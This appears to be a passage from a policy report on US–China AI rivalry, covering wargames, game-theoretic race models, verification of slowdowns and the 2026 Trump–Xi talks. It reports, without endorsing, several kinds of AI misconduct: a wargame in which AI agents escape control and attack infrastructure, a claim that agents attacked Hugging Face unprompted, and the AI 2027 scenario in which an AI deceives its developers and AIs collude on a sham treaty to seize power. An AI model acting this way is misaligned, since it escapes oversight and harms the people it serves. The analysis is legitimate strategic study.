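Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. The more strongly they believed in this advantage, the more seriously they considered options that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI threatening humanity wanted to slow Chinese AI or speed up American AI. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

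Many of the proposals were fairly mild. Players often suggested investing more money and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give American laboratories access to private or even classified data. These measures are meant to speed up American AI development, and Beijing could tolerate them more easily than sabotage.

The willingness to skip procedures is more worrying. When departments review a proposal, an agency that doubts the intelligence can object. In the earlier example of a sudden jump in a laboratory's electricity use, about five out of six alarms were false. A president who acted on such an alarm without the usual review would skip the step most likely to catch the mistake.

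The exercises support Karl Mueller's argument that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter at least as much as the technology, but they do not show that players' beliefs about AGI caused their recommendations. A player who already wanted to confront China might have found the case for a first-mover advantage convincing for that reason. A better test would randomly assign different information to similar groups and compare their recommendations.

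*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS ran in early 2023 for people with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS varied what the players knew about a rival great power's use of AI across its national security system, and the differences had no observable effect on strategy. This does not contradict *Two Moonshots*, because a rival with better military software is much less frightening than one that may be about to win permanently. But it suggests that knowing a rival has powerful AI would not be enough on its own to make experienced officials take drastic measures.

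Nobody plays China in Two Moonshots. RAND wrote both turns in advance, so a team could recommend sabotaging the Chinese programme and never find out how China would respond. The format may also encourage bold recommendations. A commentary in War on the Rocks warns that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers do not have. When the chair wants a recommendation for the president within two hours, players can feel that they are not taking part properly if they suggest waiting for more information, though a real president might well choose to wait.

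The second turn also describes the problem that Beijing is more likely to face, in which an American company claims to have AGI and wants government backing. A Chinese committee would have to judge that claim with less access to the company than Washington would have, and it might see the request as the start of a military programme. RAND's players could offer only an American guess about how that committee would react.

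In another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise, AI gives China an advantage in cyber operations. Players reportedly favoured either acquiring the Chinese model or disrupting it. At first, the model's owner might not be able to tell which of the two was happening.

### When nobody knows who attacked

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game in which the government does not know whom it is fighting. A cyberattack strikes autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents, whose goals are unknown, have spread through systems around the world and are taking over factories.

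During the first turn, the players favoured completely different policies depending on whom they suspected:

- If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also stop Beijing from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI had escaped control, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before it spread further.

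The players recognised that they could not mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its close cooperation. If Washington blamed Beijing for something a runaway AI had done, it would alienate the partner it most needed and give Beijing reason to prepare for war.

Whoever was responsible, the players would have strengthened the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolated data centres that might be compromised, and prepared to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. A government is likely to know least about who attacked it, and whether another attack is coming, in the first hours of a crisis.

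The scenario hid the attacker and asked the players about attribution, so it was predictable that they discussed it. The useful finding is that they preferred incompatible responses. The scenario also seems less far-fetched than when the runs began in spring 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since attacked Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to.

According to figures from Smith and colleagues, 17 of the 50 players were current or former American officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another included only one. Players in all four groups argued about who was responsible, so the arguments were probably not peculiar to think-tank analysts. But all four groups were advising an American president, and a Chinese committee might be slower or much quicker to blame Washington.

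### An AI agent plays Beijing

*Red Kraken* describes a game that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026. Members of two House committees, one on homeland security and one on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027. Chinese forces had in effect quarantined the island, and Beijing wanted to delay American reinforcements by disrupting the transport network. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, such as stolen login details, false sensor readings and instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads. A side won a target if it placed at least three more tokens on it than its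 opponent did.

The lawmakers spread their defences widely. In the first move, the agent concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then hit the ports again, along with the commercial software that connects shippers, carriers and the armed forces. In the last move, it attacked undefended AI systems that forecast demand and schedule cargo, aiming to corrupt the information Americans were using to make decisions. CSIS concludes that Beijing could gain more from delay and confusion than from permanent damage.

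The rules probably explain part of this result. Suppose each side has 30 tokens. If the defender puts three on every target, an attacker who sees this can put six on each of five targets and win all five. Almost any opponent who moved second could beat an evenly spread defence somewhere, whether or not they reasoned like China's leaders.

The game was about Taiwan, not an AI breakthrough, so it is only indirect evidence of how China would respond to one. If Beijing wanted to slow an American laboratory, it could use similar methods against the laboratory's power supply, software suppliers or training data. But an agent trained on past operations will tend to repeat them, and none of those operations was a response to a rival that seemed close to superintelligence. Past cases would also be a poor guide if Chinese leaders thought their country's survival was at stake.

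CSIS considers the agent effective at mimicking Beijing, but it reports no separate test of this. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, an institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which an AI played Russia during a crisis in the Arctic. The exercise also assessed whether the AI's behaviour was consistent with recognisable Russian practice. Such a test can detect absurd behaviour, but it cannot confirm a prediction about a situation that neither Russia nor China has been in. The same difficulty would apply to a human expert playing Xi Jinping.

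### When both countries race

In game-theoretic models, both governments make choices, but the models simplify them drastically. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lets each country either develop AGI at a steady pace or accelerate by giving less attention to safety. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI first.

The first country to build AGI receives a benefit *A*. The other can still adopt the technology later, so it receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both accelerate or both are cautious, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when AGI arrives, which represents accidents, misuse and the danger of war.

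Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a one-in-four chance of coming first. If both countries hold back, each can expect half of 10 plus half of 2, which is 6. If only one races, it can expect three-quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 2, which is 8, and the other can expect 4. The danger from racing then reduces both of these values by the same amount.

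| | If the danger costs 1 | If the danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 6 each | 6 each |
| **Only one races** | Racer 7, other 3 | Racer 5, other 1 |
| **Both race** | 5 each | 3 each |

When the danger subtracts 1 point, a country whose rival holds back gets 7 points by racing and 6 by holding back. If the rival races, the country gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both countries race and get 5, although both would get 6 if they both held back.

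When the danger takes away 3 points, a country with a cautious rival gets 5 points for racing and 6 for holding back, so if both are holding back, neither has a reason to change. But if the rival races, racing is still better, bringing 3 points instead of 1. The countries could therefore settle into either restraint or a race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

The switch comes where the cost of the danger equals what a country gains by racing against a cautious rival:

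(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) = *c*

With these numbers, the left side is 0.25 × 8, or 2. If the loss from the danger is less than 2, both race. If it is more, restraint becomes possible but is not guaranteed.

The payoffs also determine how much a country must trust its rival before it holds back. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will hold back. If the danger lowers the payoffs by 3, holding back is worth 6*q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) and racing is worth 5*q* + 3 × (1 − *q*), so holding back is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. If the danger lowered them by 10, the threshold would fall to one-fifth. The more leaders fear the technology, the less they need to trust a rival in order to cooperate.

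Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the benefits and dangers in the same way. If they do not, the country that cares more about coming first can draw the other into a race. Suppose the danger is set at 1 and Washington sees the payoffs above, but Beijing thinks coming first is worth only 5. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, because it would get 3.5 that way and 3.25 by racing alone. But Washington will race whatever Beijing does, so Beijing will race too, because that gives it 2.5 instead of the 1.75 it would get by holding back. American leaders have talked much more than Chinese leaders about the importance of coming first, so this version may be more realistic than one in which they think alike.

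If the Chinese government would rather follow the United States and make better use of American technology than come first, it would have no reason to race, even when Washington did. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that such a second-mover advantage would change the game.

The model may also understate the value of unilateral caution. It assumes that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, even if the cautious country reaches AGI first, so a country that holds back alone loses ground and prevents nothing. If they suffered the harm only when a country that had accelerated got there first, holding back alone would give both countries a one-in-four chance of avoiding it. Under that assumption, once the harm exceeded 8, each country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did.

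### What changes when AGI gets close

Governments can revise their choices as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a round, each country receives a smaller return from ordinary AI progress and chooses again. Because they choose repeatedly, the countries can threaten to punish cheating. For example, both can agree to hold back until one of them races, after which both race until AGI arrives.

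Suppose a round without AGI is worth 1 to each country if both hold back and 0.5 if both race, and 1.5 to a country that races alone. Let *p* be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and let the danger cost 1 as before. Holding back throughout is worth

6 + *p* / (1 − *p*)

because the last round is worth 6 and there will be *p* / (1 − *p*) earlier rounds on average. Cheating now, with both racing afterwards, is worth

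7 − 0.5*p* + 0.5*p*² / (1 − *p*)

Holding back and cheating are worth the same when *p*, the chance that AGI arrives in each round, is 50%. If *p* is 10%, holding back is worth 15 and cheating 10.6, so an agreement can last. If *p* is 80%, holding back is worth 6.25 and cheating about 6.9, so the agreement collapses.

Automating AI research would probably bring AGI closer, so it could end an agreement that had worked for years, even if neither government became more hostile. But this depends on how dangerous leaders think racing is. If they count the danger as a loss of 3 in this example, the agreement survives however close AGI is.

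The threat of punishment also works only if each country can tell when the other is cheating. Abraham and colleagues conclude that restraint requires ways to share information and check what the other side is doing. Without them, a country might race because it wrongly believes its rival is already racing.

### Mutual sabotage as an equilibrium

Countries can also try to slow each other down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by RAND, models the United States and China in a series of games. In the first, both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so mutual sabotage is the equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its policy alone.

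Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that might follow a breakthrough. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and its spread to others.

Repetition makes things worse in Root's model, even though repeated games are a standard explanation for how rivals learn to cooperate. One possible reason is that a country will not sacrifice anything now for a good reputation if it expects its rival to have an unstoppable weapon soon. The same thing happened in the example above when AGI was likely to arrive in the next round. If Fearon is right that AI is unlikely to produce such a weapon against a nuclear power, both countries have a longer future to protect and more reason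 to cooperate.

The result of Root's first game depends on sabotage being worthwhile even if the other side retaliates. In the earlier example of repeated sabotage, mutual sabotage was no longer the equilibrium once the risk of war in each round was raised from 0.5% to 2%.

There is also no public sign yet that the two countries are acting like the players in this game. If they are waiting because AGI seems far off, convincing evidence of automated AI research could quickly change their behaviour.

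Root and Abraham and colleagues agree that a shared danger can make cooperation possible. This conclusion is reasonable, but it does not show that American and Chinese leaders see such a danger, because the researchers assumed the shared cost when they set their models' payoffs. Predicting a real decision would require knowing what payoffs Trump and Xi expected.

### The story told in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2026 China's leader brings the country's AI companies together and sends most of their new chips to a single guarded site. Some Chinese officials discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to take away the West's advantage in chips.

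In the fictional scenario "AI 2027", Chinese spies steal the latest model from OpenBrain, an American AI company, in early 2027, as OpenBrain's AI takes over more of its research. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, a Chinese AI company. The attacks do little damage because DeepCent's site is cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

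By the summer, AI is doing most of OpenBrain's research. The White House fears that a lead of a few months could undermine nuclear deterrence. It tightens chip controls, and officials consider striking Chinese data centres. The scenario has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing despite evidence that its AI is deceiving it. The American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a sham treaty, take control and kill almost everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down to build a safer system, give OpenBrain most of the computing power of its domestic competitors, and eventually reach a deal with China. The two countries do not go to war with each other in either ending.

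The story is useful for finding decisions that governments may not have planned for. For example, a president might order sabotage in response to a theft without having decided what to do if the sabotage failed. But the story is not evidence of what either government would do, because its authors made every choice for both. The American cyberattacks fail because the authors gave DeepCent a well-defended site. They could have written a successful attack, or a president who decided not to attack.

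A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If it needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only about an 11% chance. "AI 2027" drew partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, so a similar outcome in another such exercise would only weakly confirm its scenario.

One of *AI 2027*'s predictions about Beijing already looks wrong. In late 2026 China's leading laboratories were still separate companies, and Beijing was keeping out American chips they could have used. The Chinese leader in the scenario would have sent those chips to DeepCent.

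## Reassurance, restraint and talks

A country that leads in AI can try to prevent an attack by its rival by making the attack likely to fail, threatening to punish it, or giving the rival less reason to attack. Karl Mueller sets out these approaches in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, calling them "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Most governments would want some of each, but a measure that helps with one can undermine another.

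### Three ways to avert an attack

Protection includes shooting down missiles, hiding and hardening facilities, and keeping enough spare capacity to continue the work after losing a site. The country pays for most of this in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Partial protection may be worth little, because the attacker can strike whatever is still exposed. Protection also deters cheap attacks less, since a state may try a cyberattack that costs almost nothing even if it is very unlikely to succeed. Mueller's first approach also includes destroying the rival's means of attack in advance, which could start the war the defender wanted to avoid.

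Threats of punishment cost less in advance, but the rival has to believe them. American and Chinese nuclear weapons probably deter a large missile attack on either country's AI industry, but do much less to deter a small attack that the attacker can deny. A threat to damage the attacker's AI programme may not deter a country that is losing the race, because its programme is less valuable than its rival's.

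Reassurance could include sharing technology, being open about a project's aims, or deliberately leaving some AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly, so Beijing would pay most attention to whatever confirmed its suspicions of Washington. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well. By that standard, a steady supply of chips, which Washington could cut off, would work better than a single large shipment.

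These approaches conflict. A data centre cannot be both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure a rival. Sharing technology reduces suspicion but strengthens the country that receives it. A threat to retaliate requires weapons that the rival may think are for a first strike.

Hiding facilities protects them from missiles but also stops the rival from checking what happens inside. Suppose American companies started building bunkers for their chips that would be ready in eighteen months. The bunkers could not hurt China, but Beijing might suspect that they were for a project it would want to stop, and conclude that it had eighteen months to do so.

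Some protective measures are less alarming. Spare capacity at publicly known sites makes an attack less useful without hiding anything. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks make punishment more credible and retaliation against the wrong country less likely. Both would help whichever country was ahead, but spare capacity would be harder for China to set aside because it has fewer chips.

### Promises by the leading country

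Patell and Guest explore a strategy of restraint in which the United States would keep its lead but promise not to use it to threaten its rivals' survival. It would ask the country behind it only to refrain from a preventive attack.

Making a large sacrifice may not prove that a leader has good intentions. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 10 to a leader who wants peace and 50 to one who plans to crush the rival later. The aggressive leader would make any sacrifice that the peaceful one would, so the rival could not tell them apart.

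A deposit that the leader would lose by attacking could work better. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 10 to the aggressive leader too. If a third party held assets worth more than 40 to that leader, and would keep them if the leader attacked, even an aggressive leader would do better to keep its promise. But the deposit would have to be worth much more if AI made the prize larger, and money might lose its value as a deposit if AI made the leader far richer.

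Patell and Guest therefore suggest that the United States deposit many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To avoid losing them, the United States would have to capture the chips at the same time as it attacked, which would be harder than attacking the rival alone.

American policy is moving in the opposite direction. On 20 November 2026, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). China is already in a similar arrangement involuntarily, because some of its companies rent chips in countries where Washington can cut off their access.

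The leader could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries. This would reassure a rival only if it believed that every system it knew about had this limit and that the leader had no secret systems. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train them away.

Automated AI research makes this harder, because a system that refuses to plan an attack might still help build a successor that would plan one. Each generation would have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest warn that a method for making an AI's behaviour this hard to change could also preserve bad rules, or prevent people from correcting dangerous goals.

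Their proposals for changing American institutions are more practical and would do more to help a promise survive a change of president. Congress could require presidents to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one. A future president who wanted to break the promise would then also have to break the law or get it repealed.

The wording of the law would matter. A 2014 bill defined significant conflicts partly as combat operations that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, but an attack with new AI weapons might be over in a day. Presidents have also often used force without asking Congress, as Trump did against Iran in 2025, so Beijing would have reason to doubt even a well-written law.

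If China were ahead, no independent legislature could restrain Xi or his successor. China promised in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and every leader since has kept that promise, but many American officials doubt that it would hold in a war. They would probably be just as sceptical of a Chinese promise about AI.

But complete trust may be unnecessary. In the earlier example, three estimates of 60% put the overall danger at about 22%, enough to make attacking worthwhile. If reassurance left two of them unchanged but lowered to 40% the chance that the rival would use its advantage to destroy other countries, the danger would fall to about 14%, and attacking would no longer be worthwhile. The promise might also need to last only until the follower caught up.

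### Resilience instead of trust

Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes a strategy that depends less on believing the rival's promises. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he recommends four things:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- Washington would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere.
- It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.
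- It would make its AI industry and the rest of society much harder to disrupt.

The promise would bar the follower from using sabotage to stop a breakthrough and the leader from attacking to keep a monopoly. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he relies mostly on resilience. A new US president could quickly abandon the promise, but would still have little to gain from attacking China's AI industry if it had plenty of spare capacity.

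Some parts of the plan conflict. Mazarr suggests hiding some AI infrastructure, but if China did the same, American intelligence would learn less about it. Avoiding a decisive gap would reassure both countries, but the United States uses export controls to keep China behind. To make Beijing feel secure enough not to threaten sabotage, Washington might have to let China buy more chips.

The plan also depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, with many advances taking years to produce real advantages. He admits that a single profound threshold could change how leaders think. If a laboratory automated its research and was soon working four times as fast as before, leaders might see that as such a threshold, even if nobody could yet turn its discoveries into weapons.

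Frelinger and Mueller ask even less of the rival in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026. They recommend that Washington make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. They base the strategy on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible.

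AGI Rideout does not depend on a promise that Beijing would have to believe and a new president would have to renew. China could adopt the same strategy, and may need it more because it is more likely to be behind. But riding out a rival's lead is realistic only if defences can keep up. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces will survive advances in AI, a country that is behind should have time to adapt. It could, however, go bankrupt trying to defend itself if, as Pimpale argues, AI makes the leader's weapons far cheaper.

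Preparing to counter new weapons could alarm the other country too. If the United States built tens of thousands of interceptors to stop missiles designed by Chinese AI, those interceptors could also threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Slowing down together

Resilience would let both countries continue automating AI research, so each would still have reason to fear the other's progress. They could instead agree to slow down. RAND's Prisoner's Dilemma study suggests this is possible if both governments are worried enough about the risks of rushing.

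If both countries held AI research to the same speed, the leader would give up more. In the earlier case, a laboratory starts four months ahead and works at twice its old speed, so its lead grows to 16 months in a year. If that laboratory were American and returned to its old speed, its lead would stay at four months. It would give up 12 months of progress, while a Chinese rival still working at the old speed would give up nothing. Washington would probably demand something in return, such as inspections in China, unless it feared the technology enough to want a delay anyway. If China were ahead, Beijing would have to give up more.

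Cheating on an agreement would be tempting because a laboratory that secretly worked at four times the old speed would gain three months on its rival every month. If inspectors discovered this after one month, the harm would be fairly small, but after six months the laboratory would have gained a year and a half. Inspectors would therefore need to detect violations quickly as well as reliably.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes putting most of the compute for the most advanced AI in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation would coordinate AI development there, so governments would have fewer sites to watch. At first, it would make decisions somewhat as the European Coal and Steel Community did. The Community began managing the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four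 other countries in 1952, and its founders hoped to make another war between France and Germany impossible.

The comparison shows that former enemies can share control of an industry with military uses. But France and West Germany were becoming partners against the Soviet Union, while the United States and China would each be sharing their most valuable technology with their main rival. A new leader would probably find a joint organisation harder to abandon than a personal promise, especially if some of the chips were in other countries, but Trump and Xi would be reluctant to create one for the same reason.

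A more ordinary agreement would be easier to make but easier to leave. Obama's government negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without Senate approval of it as a treaty, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. The Senate did approve the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union that limited missile defences, and it lasted thirty years before George W. Bush withdrew. Formal approval may help an agreement last, but Beijing could not count on it to bind future presidents.

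### Why AI is hard to inspect

Governments would need a way to check that a slowdown was real. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that this is unusually hard because AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, so inspectors would have to examine a system closely to tell what it was for. AI is also part of so many industries and weapons that a close examination could reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement.

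AI is harder to inspect than other technologies. Outsiders can usually distinguish a warship from a cargo ship without going aboard. An inspector has to enter a nuclear power plant to check what happens to its fuel, but learns little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. To find out whether an AI system plans deliveries or air strikes, an inspector might need its code, its training data and information about how people use it. A government could reasonably fear that the inspector would copy the system or look for weaknesses to exploit in a war.

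Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI itself will fail, so they propose making its military uses easier to recognise. A group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set rules for military systems. These systems might have to carry a digital marker, use special chips or isolated networks, and explain their decisions in a way auditors could understand. Countries outside the group would have to follow the rules to buy its most advanced military AI.

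They note that policy choices have separated military and civilian technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, both countries were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets still launched from pads above ground. This made it much easier for others to tell a missile force from a space programme.

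Companies might join the cartel to avoid losing customers. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Once armed forces had built their systems around the cartel's rules, changing them would be slow and expensive, so the arrangement might outlast the leaders who set it up.

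But the cartel would do little about automated AI research. Its rules might help Beijing recognise an American missile guided by AI, but a company that used AI agents to train its next model would be doing civilian work on civilian chips. The rules would not require the company to mark this work as military, even if it did more than any weapon to change the balance of power.

Vaynman and Volpe also assume that reaching AGI first would not let a country eliminate its rivals. They accept that if it did, cartel members might have too much reason to cheat. Leaders who share their assumption would have less reason to attack, so the cartel would work best when the danger of war was already fairly low.

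### What inspectors could count

Inspectors could check hardware more easily than how people use it. They could visit a data centre, count its chips and compare the total with the manufacturer's sales records. They could also meter the site's electricity use, which would let them confirm that chips had been switched off without seeing any code. A site with 100,000 H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts, so if its owners agreed to switch off half of them, consumption should fall to roughly 65 megawatts.

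Inspectors could check a limit on chips more easily than a promise to use the chips only to serve customers, because research agents can run on the same machines. To tell the two uses apart, they would need information about what the chips are computing, which companies would be reluctant to share. Governments would therefore have to choose between limits on chips, which they can check, and limits on automated research, which they care about more.

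Switching off chips would be a crude way to slow research. It would also affect hospitals, shops and other businesses that rent computing power. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, a laboratory would make up for losing half its chips in less than eight months. The two governments would have to keep tightening the limit to get the same effect.

They would also have to agree on a fair limit. If both countries switched off half their chips, the United States would keep its large advantage. If both had to stay below the same total, the United States would have to switch off many more chips than China. Washington would probably prefer equal percentage cuts, and Beijing would probably prefer the same cap for both.

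Inspections of declared sites could not rule out secret ones, which a country might fill with some of the roughly one million AI chips that nobody can trace. To look for secret sites, inspectors would need the right to visit suspicious buildings, and neither government has offered that right.

### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, they set up a Board of Trade. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says that the May and September meetings produced agreements on trade and on better communication about AI risks. The specific plans for AI came in September, when Xi visited Washington for three days.

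On 26 September, both governments announced that they would create a channel to handle AI incidents, much as CSIS had proposed before the May meeting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also planned to hold AI talks in November. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, but its one-page statement gave few details.

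The White House gave more attention to the technology's name, saying that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". It said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) describes the dialogue as covering the technology's risks and benefits.

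Trump made clear the same day that he had not agreed to slow down, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and was at least a year ahead of China. He also said he did not want to open American AI to China while the United States was leading. A joint slowdown would require him to give way on both points. His estimate of the lead is longer than most outside estimates, so he may overestimate what he would be giving up.

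The leaders met again for an hour on 19 November, during a regional summit in Shenzhen. According to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. China's official account also said they would write an "action plan" for a stable relationship, CNA reports. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's article appeared.

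American officials gave more details of the AI discussions the next day. Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ reports that nobody explained what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff also quotes him as saying that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions.

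Xi's call for human control fits Bessent's account, but it does not confirm that China accepted a rule about every military decision. In November 2024, Biden and Xi reached a narrower understanding that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is accurate, that understanding has outlasted Biden's presidency and now covers more than nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how it could check the other's compliance.

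| Measure | Whose account | What the governments have done |
|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Agreed to create it |
| Talks on AI's risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Planned them for November |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | China, September, though both reported faster work on the subject | Agreed to sign it |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Bessent, November; Xi called more generally for human control of AI | Reached an understanding, by Bessent's account |
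| Action plan for a stable relationship | China, November | Agreed to write it |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, November | Announced them without details |

None of the terms in these accounts limits automated AI research or requires either country to tell the other about it. A company could let AI do all its research without breaking a rule that humans must take part in military decisions. The incident channel could help if research agents escaped and attacked a foreign network, but neither government would learn from it that a company in the other country, such as Anthropic or Zhipu, had automated its research.

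The planned dialogue and the guardrails could cover automated AI research if both governments wanted them to. The governments could begin by agreeing on which signs of automated research would justify a question through the incident channel. This would not require either country to slow down or show the other its code.

Even this modest progress depends heavily on the two leaders. At Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That may reassure Xi for now, but it gives him reason to worry about Trump's successor. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a restraint on people in Washington who want a harder line.

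The Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections on 3 November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit. If Beijing expects the next president to be more hostile, it may want an agreement with Trump soon, but it will also have less reason to believe that the agreement will last.
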